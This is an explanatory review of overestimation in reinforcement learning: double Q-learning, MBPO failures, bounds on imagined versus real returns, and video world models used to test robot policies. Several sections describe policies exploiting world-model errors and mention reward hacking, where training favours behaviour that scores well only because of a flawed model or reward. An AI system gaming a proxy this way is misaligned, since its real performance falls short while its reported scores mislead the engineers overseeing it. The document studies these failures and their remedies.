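The explosion requires both untrained values and a preference for the action with the highest value. Q-learning has this preference because its update takes a maximum over action values, which inflates them even when all the experience is real. This is the optimizer's curse, except that each inflated value also becomes a target for updating other values.

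van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated the effect with roulette. The player chooses between 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, and an option to walk away with nothing further lost. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $22. No world model was involved, and the simulated wheel paid the correct odds.

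The size of the bias depends on the number of actions. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider m equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. On average, the highest estimate is then too high by

(m − 1) / (m + 1)

That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. They also prove that the errors need not be independent. If the errors average zero across the actions but are not all zero, the highest estimate must be too high, whatever caused the errors.

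Double Q-learning keeps two value functions, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one, chosen at random. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the next state, but uses B's estimate of that action's value. Suppose two ways of lifting a box both succeed 60% of the time. A's estimates are 0.75 and 0.55, while B's, learned from other attempts, are 0.58 and 0.62. Ordinary Q-learning would use 0.75 as its target, while double Q-learning uses 0.58. The method can underestimate values because the action with the highest estimate in A is not always the best one.

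DQN, a Q-learning agent with a deep neural network, overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the action and an older copy to value it. Its estimates were much closer to the returns it earned, and its median score was 114.7% of a human player's, compared with 93.5% for DQN. Overestimation does not always harm play. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its values, so a high score does not prove that an agent's value estimates are accurate.

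The older copy is not a fully independent check, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. Imagined experience weakens the method further, because the method relies on A and B learning from different samples and so making different errors. If both learn from one world model in which loose plastic never slips, they will overrate the same grasps, and neither can correct the other.

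Van Hasselt and colleagues also distinguish this inflation from a deliberate exploration bonus like the one in Dyna-Q+. A bonus raises the value of actions the agent is uncertain about, and real trials then reduce the bonus. Taking the maximum inflates values after the agent has updated them, when it appears to have evidence for them.

### MBPO on two sets of tasks

The evidence so far suggests imagined transitions mostly push values up, but a large comparison of simulated robots found that they can also push values far down.

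Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) is a widely used Dyna-style algorithm from 2019. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains two neural networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function), on real transitions. MBPO adds a group of networks that learn to predict the next state and the reward. It starts imagined rollouts from states the agent has visited, keeps them short to limit how much errors build up, and trains both the actor and the critic on a mixture of real and imagined transitions. By default, 95% of each training batch is imagined.

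*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compares MBPO with SAC on 6 tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both collections simulate walking and hopping robots with the same physics engine, which serves as the real environment here. MBPO matched or beat SAC on the Gym tasks. On six of the DeepMind tasks, it never did better than a random policy, although SAC learned from the start with the same settings. MBPO without synthetic data is just SAC, so the synthetic data must have caused the failure.

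The model's relative error is the size of its mistake divided by the size of the correct answer. This error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks but stayed above 25% on the six failed tasks. On the failed tasks with a hopping robot, it exceeded 100%, so the mistake was larger than the quantity the model was predicting. These are single-step errors on the training data.

They then varied the synthetic share of each batch from 0% (as in SAC) to 95% (as in MBPO) on two of the failed tasks, making a hopper stand and making a humanoid stand. Returns fell as the share rose, and for the humanoid even a small amount of synthetic data severely reduced them. Trying 174 combinations of settings did not help.

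Model error was only part of the problem. Replacing the learned model with the simulator allowed some learning where MBPO had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested, MBPO with a perfect model still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared the critics' values during training because they suspected overestimation. On most of the failed tasks, MBPO's critic massively underestimated the return or predicted almost none. Overestimation grew only on the tasks with a four-legged robot. A perfect model greatly reduced the massive underestimation. Layer normalization, which limits the magnitude of a critic's output, also made the values less extreme, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.

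A follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced the main cause to how MBPO trains one network to predict the next state and the reward together. If the two have very different scales, training can neglect the reward. On the humanoid task, the model predicted rewards near zero even for recorded steps whose actual rewards were much higher. Because nearly all of the critic's training data came from this model, the few correct rewards in each batch made little difference. Some critics predicted returns of around −100 million in tasks where rewards are never negative.

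Fixing That Free Lunch repairs MBPO by rescaling rewards and states separately and having the model predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one, since predicting changes had made its outputs very uncertain. Neither step was enough alone. Together they kept MBPO's good results in Gym and let it beat SAC on five of seven previously failed tasks (the follow-up counts seven failures, not six). The two exceptions were hopper tasks. Two related algorithms that filter out or penalize imagined steps when the model is uncertain also failed on the humanoid task until they received the same repair.

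A simple adjustment, such as subtracting a fixed margin from every value learned in imagination, would not work, because the same algorithm with the same settings produced critics that were far too pessimistic on some tasks and too optimistic on others. The failures are also limited evidence about Dyna in general, because DreamerV3, another Dyna-style agent, performs very well on the DeepMind tasks, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note.

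### What should train the critic

If imagined transitions can push the critic's value estimates too high or too low, one option is to exclude them from its training. de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, trained a critic on recorded data and then froze it. The frozen critic helped select promising actions in a world model, and only the actor trained on the results. On a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube, this method succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a baseline with the same number of training steps. When the imagined transitions also updated the critic, success fell to 30.7% and varied widely between runs.

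That drop is the most direct evidence for the separation, but the researchers say that the comparison changed several things at once, including the rewards and how the actor trained, so it doesn't isolate the critic's role. The world model also contributed little to the gain. A version that used the critic to improve actions without imagining any consequences reached 89.3%, against 90.9% for the full method in the same comparison. Training only the actor on imagined data can also fail. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's first study included a second algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, that trains this way, and it failed on the same six DeepMind tasks as MBPO.

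*WorldSample* lets synthetic data into the critic but rations it. Its argument for doing so is that the errors in imagined transitions add up through bootstrapping:

error in value ≈ average of (ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …)

where ε is the error at each step. If every step looks 0.01 too rewarding and γ is 0.99, the value ends up too high by 1. *WorldSample* limits the synthetic share to 30%, uses less of it while the policy is still uncertain, and balances imagined successes with imagined failures so that the critic does not see only good news. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, average success was 82%, compared with 56% for a method that used no synthetic data.

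A further test on one task, inserting a block into a hole, gave less clear results. The full method succeeded 95% of the time. Success fell to 61% without the schedule and 76% without the balancing, but was 86% with both removed, after more than three times as many training steps. The controls seem to work as a pair, but one task is not enough to determine how much each contributes. Success rates also do not measure whether the critic's predictions were accurate.

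*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) measured that accuracy directly and found that a critic trained on imagined rollouts came closer to the true average return than one trained only on stored real transitions. After training agents on five Gym tasks, the researchers froze the policy and the world model, reset the critic, and retrained it on each kind of data. To find the true average return, they ran the policy 2,048 times in the actual environment from each of 256 state-action pairs.

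A likely reason is that stored transitions come from older versions of the policy, whereas a rollout can show where the current one leads. The result comes from Gym, where Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found learned models to be fairly accurate, so it may not carry over to tasks where models do badly. Checking would require the same comparison with real returns, which took more than 500,000 runs here. That many runs are practical in a simulator, but not when each one is a robot lifting a box.

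## How policies exploit errors in a learned world model, and what limits it

Errors in a world model can distort an agent's value estimates even when nothing pushes the agent towards them. Training a policy inside the model pushes the agent towards these errors, because each update favours behaviour that scores well in the model, even if the score is wrong. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in a world model because of the model's errors and does worse in reality.

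### Why training finds favourable errors

A policy's imagined return is its real return plus the model's error. Training raises the total, and the updates are the same whether the gain comes from the real return or the error. Early on, the real return may rise along with the imagined one. Once the real return levels off, any further gain in imagined return has to come from the error.

Suppose the warehouse robot's recordings all show it pulling boxes at one speed, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Pulling faster tears the plastic. No recording shows this, and the world model wrongly predicts that faster pulls work better. If x is the increase in speed (0.5 means 50% faster), let

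real success rate = 0.60 − 0.2x²

model error = 0.2x

The imagined success rate peaks at 65% when x = 0.5, where the real rate is 55%. Training has made the robot worse while raising its competence estimate, which is now 10 points too high. The model is exactly right at the recorded speed, so engineers who tested it on the recordings would find no error.

Training steers the policy away from whatever the model underestimates, so unfavourable errors tend to go undiscovered, as in Sutton's shortcut maze. The errors that affect a trained policy's score are therefore mostly ones that raise it. Zidan and colleagues add that some methods compute gradients through the world model to find which change in behaviour would raise the predicted return. These methods can be very efficient but are more vulnerable to model errors.

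In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive. The network predicted the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The controller learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

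Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how widely the sampled predictions vary. This makes tricks that rely on a particular mistake in the model less reliable. A controller trained this way survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, well above the required 750. It scored lower in the imagined game, which the added randomness had made harder, so in this case the imagined score underestimated its real performance. But raising the temperature adds noise to the model's accurate predictions as well as its mistakes.

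### How far imagined and real returns can differ

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, the paper that introduced MBPO, proved a limit on the gap:

real return ≥ imagined return − C

C = 2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4rε_π / (1 − γ)

Here r is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount. The model error ε_m is the total variation distance between the predicted and real results of a step, averaged over the situations in the training data. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The policy shift ε_π is the same distance between the actions of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data.

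Take a maximum reward of 1, a discount of 0.99, a model error of 0.01 and no policy shift. Then

C = 2 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 198

The largest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a policy with a perfect imagined return is guaranteed a real return of at least −98. If rewards are never negative, this guarantee is uninformative, because every policy's return is at least 0.

The bound is so large because one wrong prediction can leave every later step in the wrong state. By step t, the chance that the imagined attempt has diverged from the real one is at most t × 0.01. Summing over all discounted steps gives two factors of 1 / (1 − γ), one because errors accumulate and one because each error can change all later rewards.

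This count is crude because t × 0.01 exceeds 100% after step 100. The bound also allows for rewards as low as −1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a tighter bound that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 for rewards between 0 and 1. Their bound requires the model error to stay within the stated limit for every state and action, and no smaller bound is possible under those conditions.

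| Discount | Largest return | Model error | Gap allowed by the MBPO bound | Gap allowed by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 198 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 0.98 |

Even under the sharper bound, a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step could overstate a return by half the maximum. These bounds describe worst cases, and typical gaps may be far smaller. But training selects policies for high imagined returns, so engineers can't assume a trained policy's gap is typical.

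### Reversed rankings

Developers often use a world model to choose between policies, and for that purpose the ranking matters more than the size of the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by rank. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

real return of A > real return of B

imagined return of B > imagined return of A

The robot's two pulling speeds are such a pair, because the model ranks them in the wrong order. The recorded speed reaches 60% in reality and the faster one 55%, but in the model the recorded speed reaches 60% and the faster one 65%.

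By this definition, a model that overestimates the performance of every policy by 20 points is not exploitable, because it ranks them correctly. An agent can safely use such a model to choose a policy, but the model's estimate of how well that policy performs will still be 20 points too high.

The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the real return and the imagined return each have a direction of fastest increase. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If they agree throughout even a small region, the ranking of all policies must be the same under both returns.

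The theorem therefore applies to every model except those that rank all policies correctly or give them all the same return. It holds for any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, including the set of all nearly optimal policies, so training a policy until it is nearly optimal doesn't avoid the problem. But the theorem proves only that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The difference in their returns may be tiny, and training may never produce those policies. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't cover most robots.

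Reward hacking is a related failure in which the reward function is wrong rather than the world model. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 by the same kind of reversal and proved that it is also unavoidable on large policy sets. Their proof does not carry over to world models, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards but a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities.

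Reward hacking and model exploitation also differ when there are only a few policies to choose from. Apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward function that differs nontrivially from the true one but never reverses the ranking of two policies. World models have no such guarantee. Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not the reverse. Suppose the true reward function rewards pressing one button and a mistaken one rewards pressing another, regardless of the state. The mistaken function reverses the ranking of two policies, which no error in a world model could do, because the state doesn't affect the reward.

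Since small reversals may be harmless, the paper also defines a tolerance ε. It ignores a reversal unless the real difference and the imagined difference both exceed ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model error of at most δ, no larger reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is no greater than

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. Planning with a discount of 0.99 at the same tolerance would require a model error of about 0.0001. A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), where ε is the tolerance and δ is the model error. This gives 10 steps in the first case.

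A two-state example shows that the formula can't be improved. A robot earns 1 for every step it stays on a walkway and nothing after it falls. It never falls if it keeps left, but has a 1% risk of falling at each step if it keeps right. With a discount of 0.99, the true values are 100 for keeping left and about 50 for keeping right. The world model swaps the two sides, so it also swaps these values.

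### A game policy trained in long imagined matches

These theorems leave open how often exploitation happens in practice and whether engineers would notice it. Kieto (2026) studied both questions in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, using a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), a game in which two teams of five heroes fight across a map and try to destroy each other's base. The game has 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 time steps, called ticks. The trained policy controlled all five heroes on one team and played against the neural network supplied with the game.

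The policy trained only on imagined games of 1,400 ticks, generated by a learned world model. Similar methods usually use imagined rollouts of 15 to 20 steps. Real games never updated the policy directly, but they provided training data for the world model and were used to choose which versions of the policy to keep. The table shows the share of real games the policy won as "radiant", one of the two sides. The stages were separate experiments, so the differences between rows don't cleanly measure the effect of each change.

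| What Kieto added at each stage | Real radiant games won |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained policy) | 0% |
| Training in short imagined games | 0% |
| Long imagined games with a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More machines | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, and rewards for intermediate goals | 33.7% |
| Continual retraining of the world model on the policy's real games | 53.0% |
| No penalty for dying, and an anchor to a trusted policy | 70.2% |

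The largest improvement came with a fix for a known error. The world model had been giving too many experience points, so the policy was learning to collect them instead of learning to win.

Before Kieto added the anchor, training kept collapsing. In two runs with very different learning rates, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates, while its results in the world model showed steady progress. The two runs needed nine resets in total.

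Kieto checked whether any measure inside the model tracked the slower run's collapse in real wins. The correlations with real wins were 0.23 for imagined reward, 0.29 for imagined experience and 0.16 for imagined deaths. The strongest was −0.37, for the randomness of the policy's actions. Real kills and real deaths had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Both fell along with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model penalized deaths and gave too much reward for experience gained safely, so avoiding fights looked like good play.

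This evidence comes from one run and a few measures, which did not include disagreement among several world models, a common warning sign. Still, an engineer watching the imagined return would have seen no reason to stop the run.

The world model's errors were concentrated in the states the policy visited. The original model predicted the right number of tower falls on the games it had first learned from (destroying towers is how a team advances). When Kieto tested it on 100 new games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. After 200 ticks, its predictions of hero and tower health were worse than assuming nothing had changed. A standard test on held-out recordings would have missed these errors, just as it would miss the error in the robot's pulling speed.

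Two measures turned the collapses into steady improvement. The first was to keep retraining the world model, drawing a quarter of each batch from the policy's 100 most recent real games. The retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number of tower falls, and its error in hero positions after 200 ticks dropped from 22.8 map cells to 9.7. To isolate the effect, Kieto froze each version of the model and trained the same starting policy in it. The policy's win rate went from 53% to 49.0% after training in the original model, and to 58.2% after training in the retrained one.

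The second measure penalized the policy for moving away from an anchor, the version with the best record in real games. A new version replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more games out of 300. In a separate comparison where all variants started from the same policy, removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while penalizing distance from the anchor prevented it. Kieto ran each variant only once. The full system, with both changes, needed no resets in 69 updates.

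The final policy won 421 of 600 games as radiant (70.2%) and none of 600 as dire, for an overall success rate of 35%. The game itself favors radiant, which always wins when the opponent plays itself. As dire, though, the opponent lasts about 2,270 ticks before losing, while the trained policy lasts about 1,290, not much longer than an untrained one.

The study also contains an optimizer's curse involving only real outcomes. Kieto chose between policies partly by their results on a fixed set of 60 radiant games. The policy that looked best before the retraining loop won 45% of those games, but only 34% of 300 held-out games that were not used for any choice. The gap was smaller with a larger selection set. The final policy won 74% of the 300 games used to approve new anchors and 70% of the held-out games.

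Even after retraining, the world model produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game and 42% as many hero deaths. The policy was weak in the same areas. It stunned an enemy before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the supplied network, and it lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto infers that a policy learns only the parts of a game that its world model represents well, but has not tested this by correcting one part and retraining. The policy also played in much the same style before the loop began.

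### Short rollouts

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, list short rollouts and deliberately conservative training objectives among the established ways to control exploitation. Janner and colleagues derived a second bound for the short rollouts that MBPO starts from real states. It implies that adding a step to a rollout of length k is worthwhile only while

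γᵏ × policy shift > model error under the current policy

A longer rollout shows more of what the current policy does, but each step adds model error. With a discount of 0.99, a policy shift of 0.05 and a model error of 0.04, the best rollout length is 23 steps. If the model error is 0.05 or more, the best length is zero. The first version of the bound assumed the worst about how model error grows as the policy changes, and always gave a best length of zero. Later measurements showed that the error grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

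In experiments on a simulated hopping robot, gradually lengthening rollouts from 1 step to 15 gave the best results, though single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. The trained policy's imagined and real returns were closely correlated. Across the other tasks, the imagined returns tended to be too low, so short rollouts can remove the overestimation of returns.

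Using a fixed rollout length means treating the model as equally reliable everywhere. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) train several networks on different samples of the same data and stop each rollout when the networks' predictions diverge by more than a set amount. This makes rollouts longer in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones. On a standard set of simulated robots, agents trained this way learned faster and reached better final results than those trained with earlier methods of the same type. Shorter rollouts can't help when single-step predictions are already poor, as in the DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed, or when the value of the last imagined state is wrong.

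### Penalties, dead ends and the limits of disagreement

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, are for agents that have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO lowers the reward wherever the world model is uncertain:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty comes from an ensemble of networks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL instead uses a cut-off, sending the agent to an absorbing state when an imagined step is too uncertain. The agent can't leave this state, which carries a low reward. A policy trained with either method has less to gain from unfamiliar situations, where most exploitable errors lie.

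Both methods rely on uncertainty being high where the model is wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that their method assumes each network can represent the real environment accurately, so that agreement between the networks indicates accuracy. But networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on a mistake, much as the two value functions in double Q-learning can.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, measured how well disagreement tracks error in an ensemble of value functions rather than world models. On a task in which a simulated dog has to run, the rank correlation between disagreement and the size of the value error was 0.68 when the agent followed its policy and 0.46 when it used their planning method. Disagreement therefore helps identify errors but misses many of them. When they added a disagreement penalty to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, its performance fell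 on all three collections of tasks.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) object in *RENEW* that conservative methods restrict exploration and generalization, which are the main reasons to have a world model. For instance, a strong penalty would stop the warehouse robot from learning to press boxes against the side of the bin, even if the model correctly predicted the result.

### Anchors, fresh data and human judgment

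An anchor limits how far training can move the policy into unfamiliar behaviour without needing an estimate of uncertainty. But it also limits improvement, so someone has to keep adjusting it and decide from real outcomes when to do so. Retraining the world model on the policy's own games corrects the errors that matter most, but only after the policy has run into them. That is acceptable in a video game, but less so for a robot that might break something.

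Kieto's system played about 46,000 real games, about 38,000 of them only to choose between policies. It used roughly 0.2 billion real ticks and 0.5 billion imagined ones. Kieto therefore does not claim that imagined training saved real experience. Because real kills and deaths tracked real wins so closely, Kieto suggests that a few games per update might give enough warning of a collapse.

RENEW repairs the world model without new real attempts. A person compares two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one, and training adjusts the model to make the chosen rollout more probable:

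P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two rollouts. The question has to be about realism. If someone sees a character walk through a wall to reach a goal and has to say which attempt did better, they may well choose that one, and training would reinforce the error.

Each preference carries little information, so the method needs many of them. In simple puzzle environments, it took about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW reduces the number by asking mainly about situations where an ensemble's predictions differ. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised a model's accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread comparisons made the model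 worse.

In these tests, the preferences came from a program that knew the true dynamics and never made a mistake. The maze experiments measured the world model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not whether a policy trained in it would exploit its errors less. Bhamidipaty and colleagues intend the method for glaring errors, such as objects passing through walls, which people could probably spot. People might not notice that a plastic wrap slides slightly too little.

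### Planning from real observations

Policies do not always noticeably exploit errors in their world models. Spieler and Behnke's method, Dream-MPC, seems likely to exploit such errors because it computes gradients through a world model to raise the predicted return. At each step, it takes five action sequences from a trained policy, adjusts each one slightly, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the real result and plans again.

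Researchers compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers suggest that this is because the planning horizon is short and the agent constantly replans, but caution that world models for other tasks may be less accurate. In the dog task, TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

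Gao and colleagues distinguish planning from training in imagination, which helps explain the result. During planning, a wrong prediction affects the choice of the next action, and the next real observation corrects the starting point. An error during training in imagination changes the policy and the value function, and later updates build on it. Dream-MPC also searches very little. The version that plans three steps ahead evaluates the world model 15 times per action, compared with 9,216 times for TD-MPC2's own planner, so it has fewer chances to find an action that a model error makes look better than it is.

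### Whether a pessimistic return is a lower bound

If engineers subtract a penalty for uncertainty from an imagined return, it is tempting to read the result as the least the agent will achieve. That is correct only if the penalty is large enough. The gap between a policy's imagined and real returns is a discounted sum over the imagined steps, and each step contributes

γ × (average value of the predicted next state − average value of the real next state)

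where "value" means the true expected return from that state. The penalized return is a guaranteed lower bound if the penalty at every step is at least this large.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and a model error of 0.01, as before, values can range from 0 to 100. A 1% error in the probabilities can therefore change the average value by 1, and the safe penalty is 0.99 per step. This penalty would cut the return of a policy that earns the full reward on every imagined step from 100 to 1. The bound is valid but hardly helps in deciding whether to deploy the policy. Lobel and Parr's sharper result would guarantee a return of about 50.

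In practice, developers use much smaller penalties, which they choose because they produce good policies. Spieler and Behnke, for example, multiply their uncertainty measure by 0.01 on every task because that worked well enough in their experiments. A penalty can lead to good policies without being large enough to give a bound. If the warehouse robot's imagined success rate is 90% and the penalty removes 20 points, the resulting 70% looks cautious but is still above the real rate of 60%. MOReL has a mathematical guarantee, but it concerns how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

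Engineers can safely pick the policy with the highest penalized return if the penalty covers the model's error for every state and action, because the bound then holds for all policies. If the penalty covers the error only for most policies, searching for the highest penalized return will tend to find a policy whose error the penalty doesn't cover.

Engineers can't tell whether a penalty is large enough without knowing how wrong the model is in the situations the trained policy will reach. Older recordings can be a misleading guide to that error, as they were for Kieto's original model. Real trials of the finished policy don't require that knowledge. The range computed earlier from the robot's 10 real grasps starts at 31%, and that figure does not depend on the world model.

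## World models used to test robot policies

Engineers can also use a world model just to test a finished policy. The policy isn't trained during the test, so it can't learn to exploit the model's errors, but its measured success rate can still be far too high.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing the robot policy OpenVLA over 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. A conventional physics simulator is cheaper to run, but someone has to build each scene in it, whereas a world model that generates video can start from a photograph.

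### From a photograph to a success rate

For the warehouse robot, the procedure would be:

1. A camera photographs a wrapped box in the bin.
2. The policy takes the photograph and the instruction and outputs a short series of movements.
3. The world model generates a video of what those movements would do.
4. The last frame goes back to the policy in place of a camera image, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the attempt ends.
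5. A person or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, watches the video and decides whether the box reached the belt.
6. The engineers repeat this with other photographs and report the share of successes.

In these tests, only the first photograph, the instruction and the policy itself are real. After the first few movements, the policy responds to generated images. A careful person may judge the result, but they are judging an event that never happened, so their verdict does not record a real outcome.

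The judge can also make mistakes. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested GPT-4o as the judge on recordings of attempts with known results. It recognized 95% of the successes in LIBERO, a robot simulator, and 81% of those on a real robot, and rarely mistook a failure for a success. These errors would make the estimates slightly too low, so inflation is more likely to come from the generated video.

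Some studies replace steps 2 and 4 with a replay. They give the world model the movements the policy made in an earlier attempt, on a real robot or in a simulator. A false image then can't mislead the policy. But replay doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, because each one has already taken place.

### How a missed grasp becomes a completed task

Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that a world model trained only on these can become too optimistic when a policy makes mistakes that the demonstrators did not. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case, in which the gripper misses the object but the object rises anyway. The policy then receives an image of a successful grasp and continues the task, so a single false frame can turn a failure into a completed delivery.

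Training adds to the problem because it rewards these models for matching all parts of the image equally, although the small area where the gripper touches the object often decides the result. When Liu and colleagues continued this kind of training, the pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model's ability to rank successful movements above failed ones stopped improving early.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, recorded where attempts failed when a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, 66% of attempts failed at grasping the small block and 16% at placing it. In a world model called DreamDojo, 6% failed at the grasp and 46% at the placement, so DreamDojo had apparently turned most of the missed grasps into successful ones. Another world model, BWM, matched the simulator's 66% for grasping.

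Errors in the generated video can also lower a policy's score as they build up from clip to clip. In one example from *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026), a bowl dissolved into a blob within seconds. A judge would probably call that attempt a failure, even if the real robot would have succeeded.

### Correct ranking, wrong level

Suppose a world model shows every success correctly but turns half of all failures into successes. A policy with a real success rate of s then scores

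imagined rate = s + 0.5 × (1 − s)

The table applies this to three policies for the warehouse robot. The last two columns use the earlier payoffs of +1 for a successful lift and −3 for a dropped box.

| Policy | Real success rate | Imagined success rate | Real gain per attempt | Imagined gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| B | 40% | 70% | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 60% | 80% | −0.6 | +0.2 |

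The imagined success rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, but all three are too high. The world model turns some failures into successes, so it most overrates the weakest policy, which fails most often. It also halves the gaps between policies. Engineers who want the best of the three would correctly choose C, but they would make a loss if they then let C lift boxes because its imagined gain is positive.

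More generally, if the world model turns a share f of failures into successes and a share m of successes into failures, then

imagined rate = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

The ranking is correct if f and m are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1. It can be wrong if they differ between policies. Suppose one policy succeeds 40% of the time and misses by a wide margin when it fails, so the world model shows only 10% of its failures as successes. That policy scores 46%. Another succeeds 30% of the time, but its near misses look so much like grasps that the model shows half of its failures as successes. It scores 65% and ranks above the first.

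Ma and colleagues judge an evaluator mainly by the correlation between imagined and real success rates across policies. A world model could score perfectly on this measure while overrating every policy. In their benchmark, people also check whether each generated attempt ended the same way as the real one, which would expose the overrating.

### Measured errors

Three studies from October and November 2026 measured the errors by comparing world models with physics simulators, which stood in for reality.

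Liu and colleagues ran several saved versions of the same policy in the LIBERO simulator and in each world model, starting from matching scenes. Two standard world models consistently overestimated success, most of all for the weaker versions. One version turned on a stove in 42% of runs in LIBERO, 58% in one of these models and 54% in the other. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so a single gap of that size could be due to chance, but the pattern held across tasks.

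GroundedDream, a proposed fix, adds failed attempts to the training data and trains a second network to compare whole generated videos with recordings of the same movements. The improved model scored the stove policy at 50%. For one family of policies, the correlation with the simulator rose from 0.53 to 0.91.

They also moved a bowl outside the area covered by the world model's training. In one task, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell by 68 percentage points. The original world model predicted a fall of 24 points, and the improved one predicted 60. In a second task, the success rate in the simulator fell by 16 points. The original model predicted 12, and the improved one predicted 16. Each success rate comes from only 25 starting positions.

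*DreamTrue* covers four policies on three two-handed tasks in two visual settings, with 10 attempts in each of the 24 conditions. The researchers replayed movements from the RoboTwin simulator, and people judged the videos without knowing which model had produced them. The average error in the success rate was 12.92 percentage points for Ctrl-World, an existing world model, and 7.08 for DreamTrue.

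| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average overestimate | 5.42 points | 0.42 points |
| Average size of error | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |

DreamTrue's average overestimate is close to zero because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out. Its estimate for any one policy may still be off by more than half a point.

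To reduce false successes without recording new failures, Li, Li and colleagues altered the ends of recorded movements and had the world model generate videos of the results. Nobody knew what would have happened in reality, but people could spot impossible events, such as an object hanging in the air. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to correct the world model. In a separate test with 160 altered movements, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

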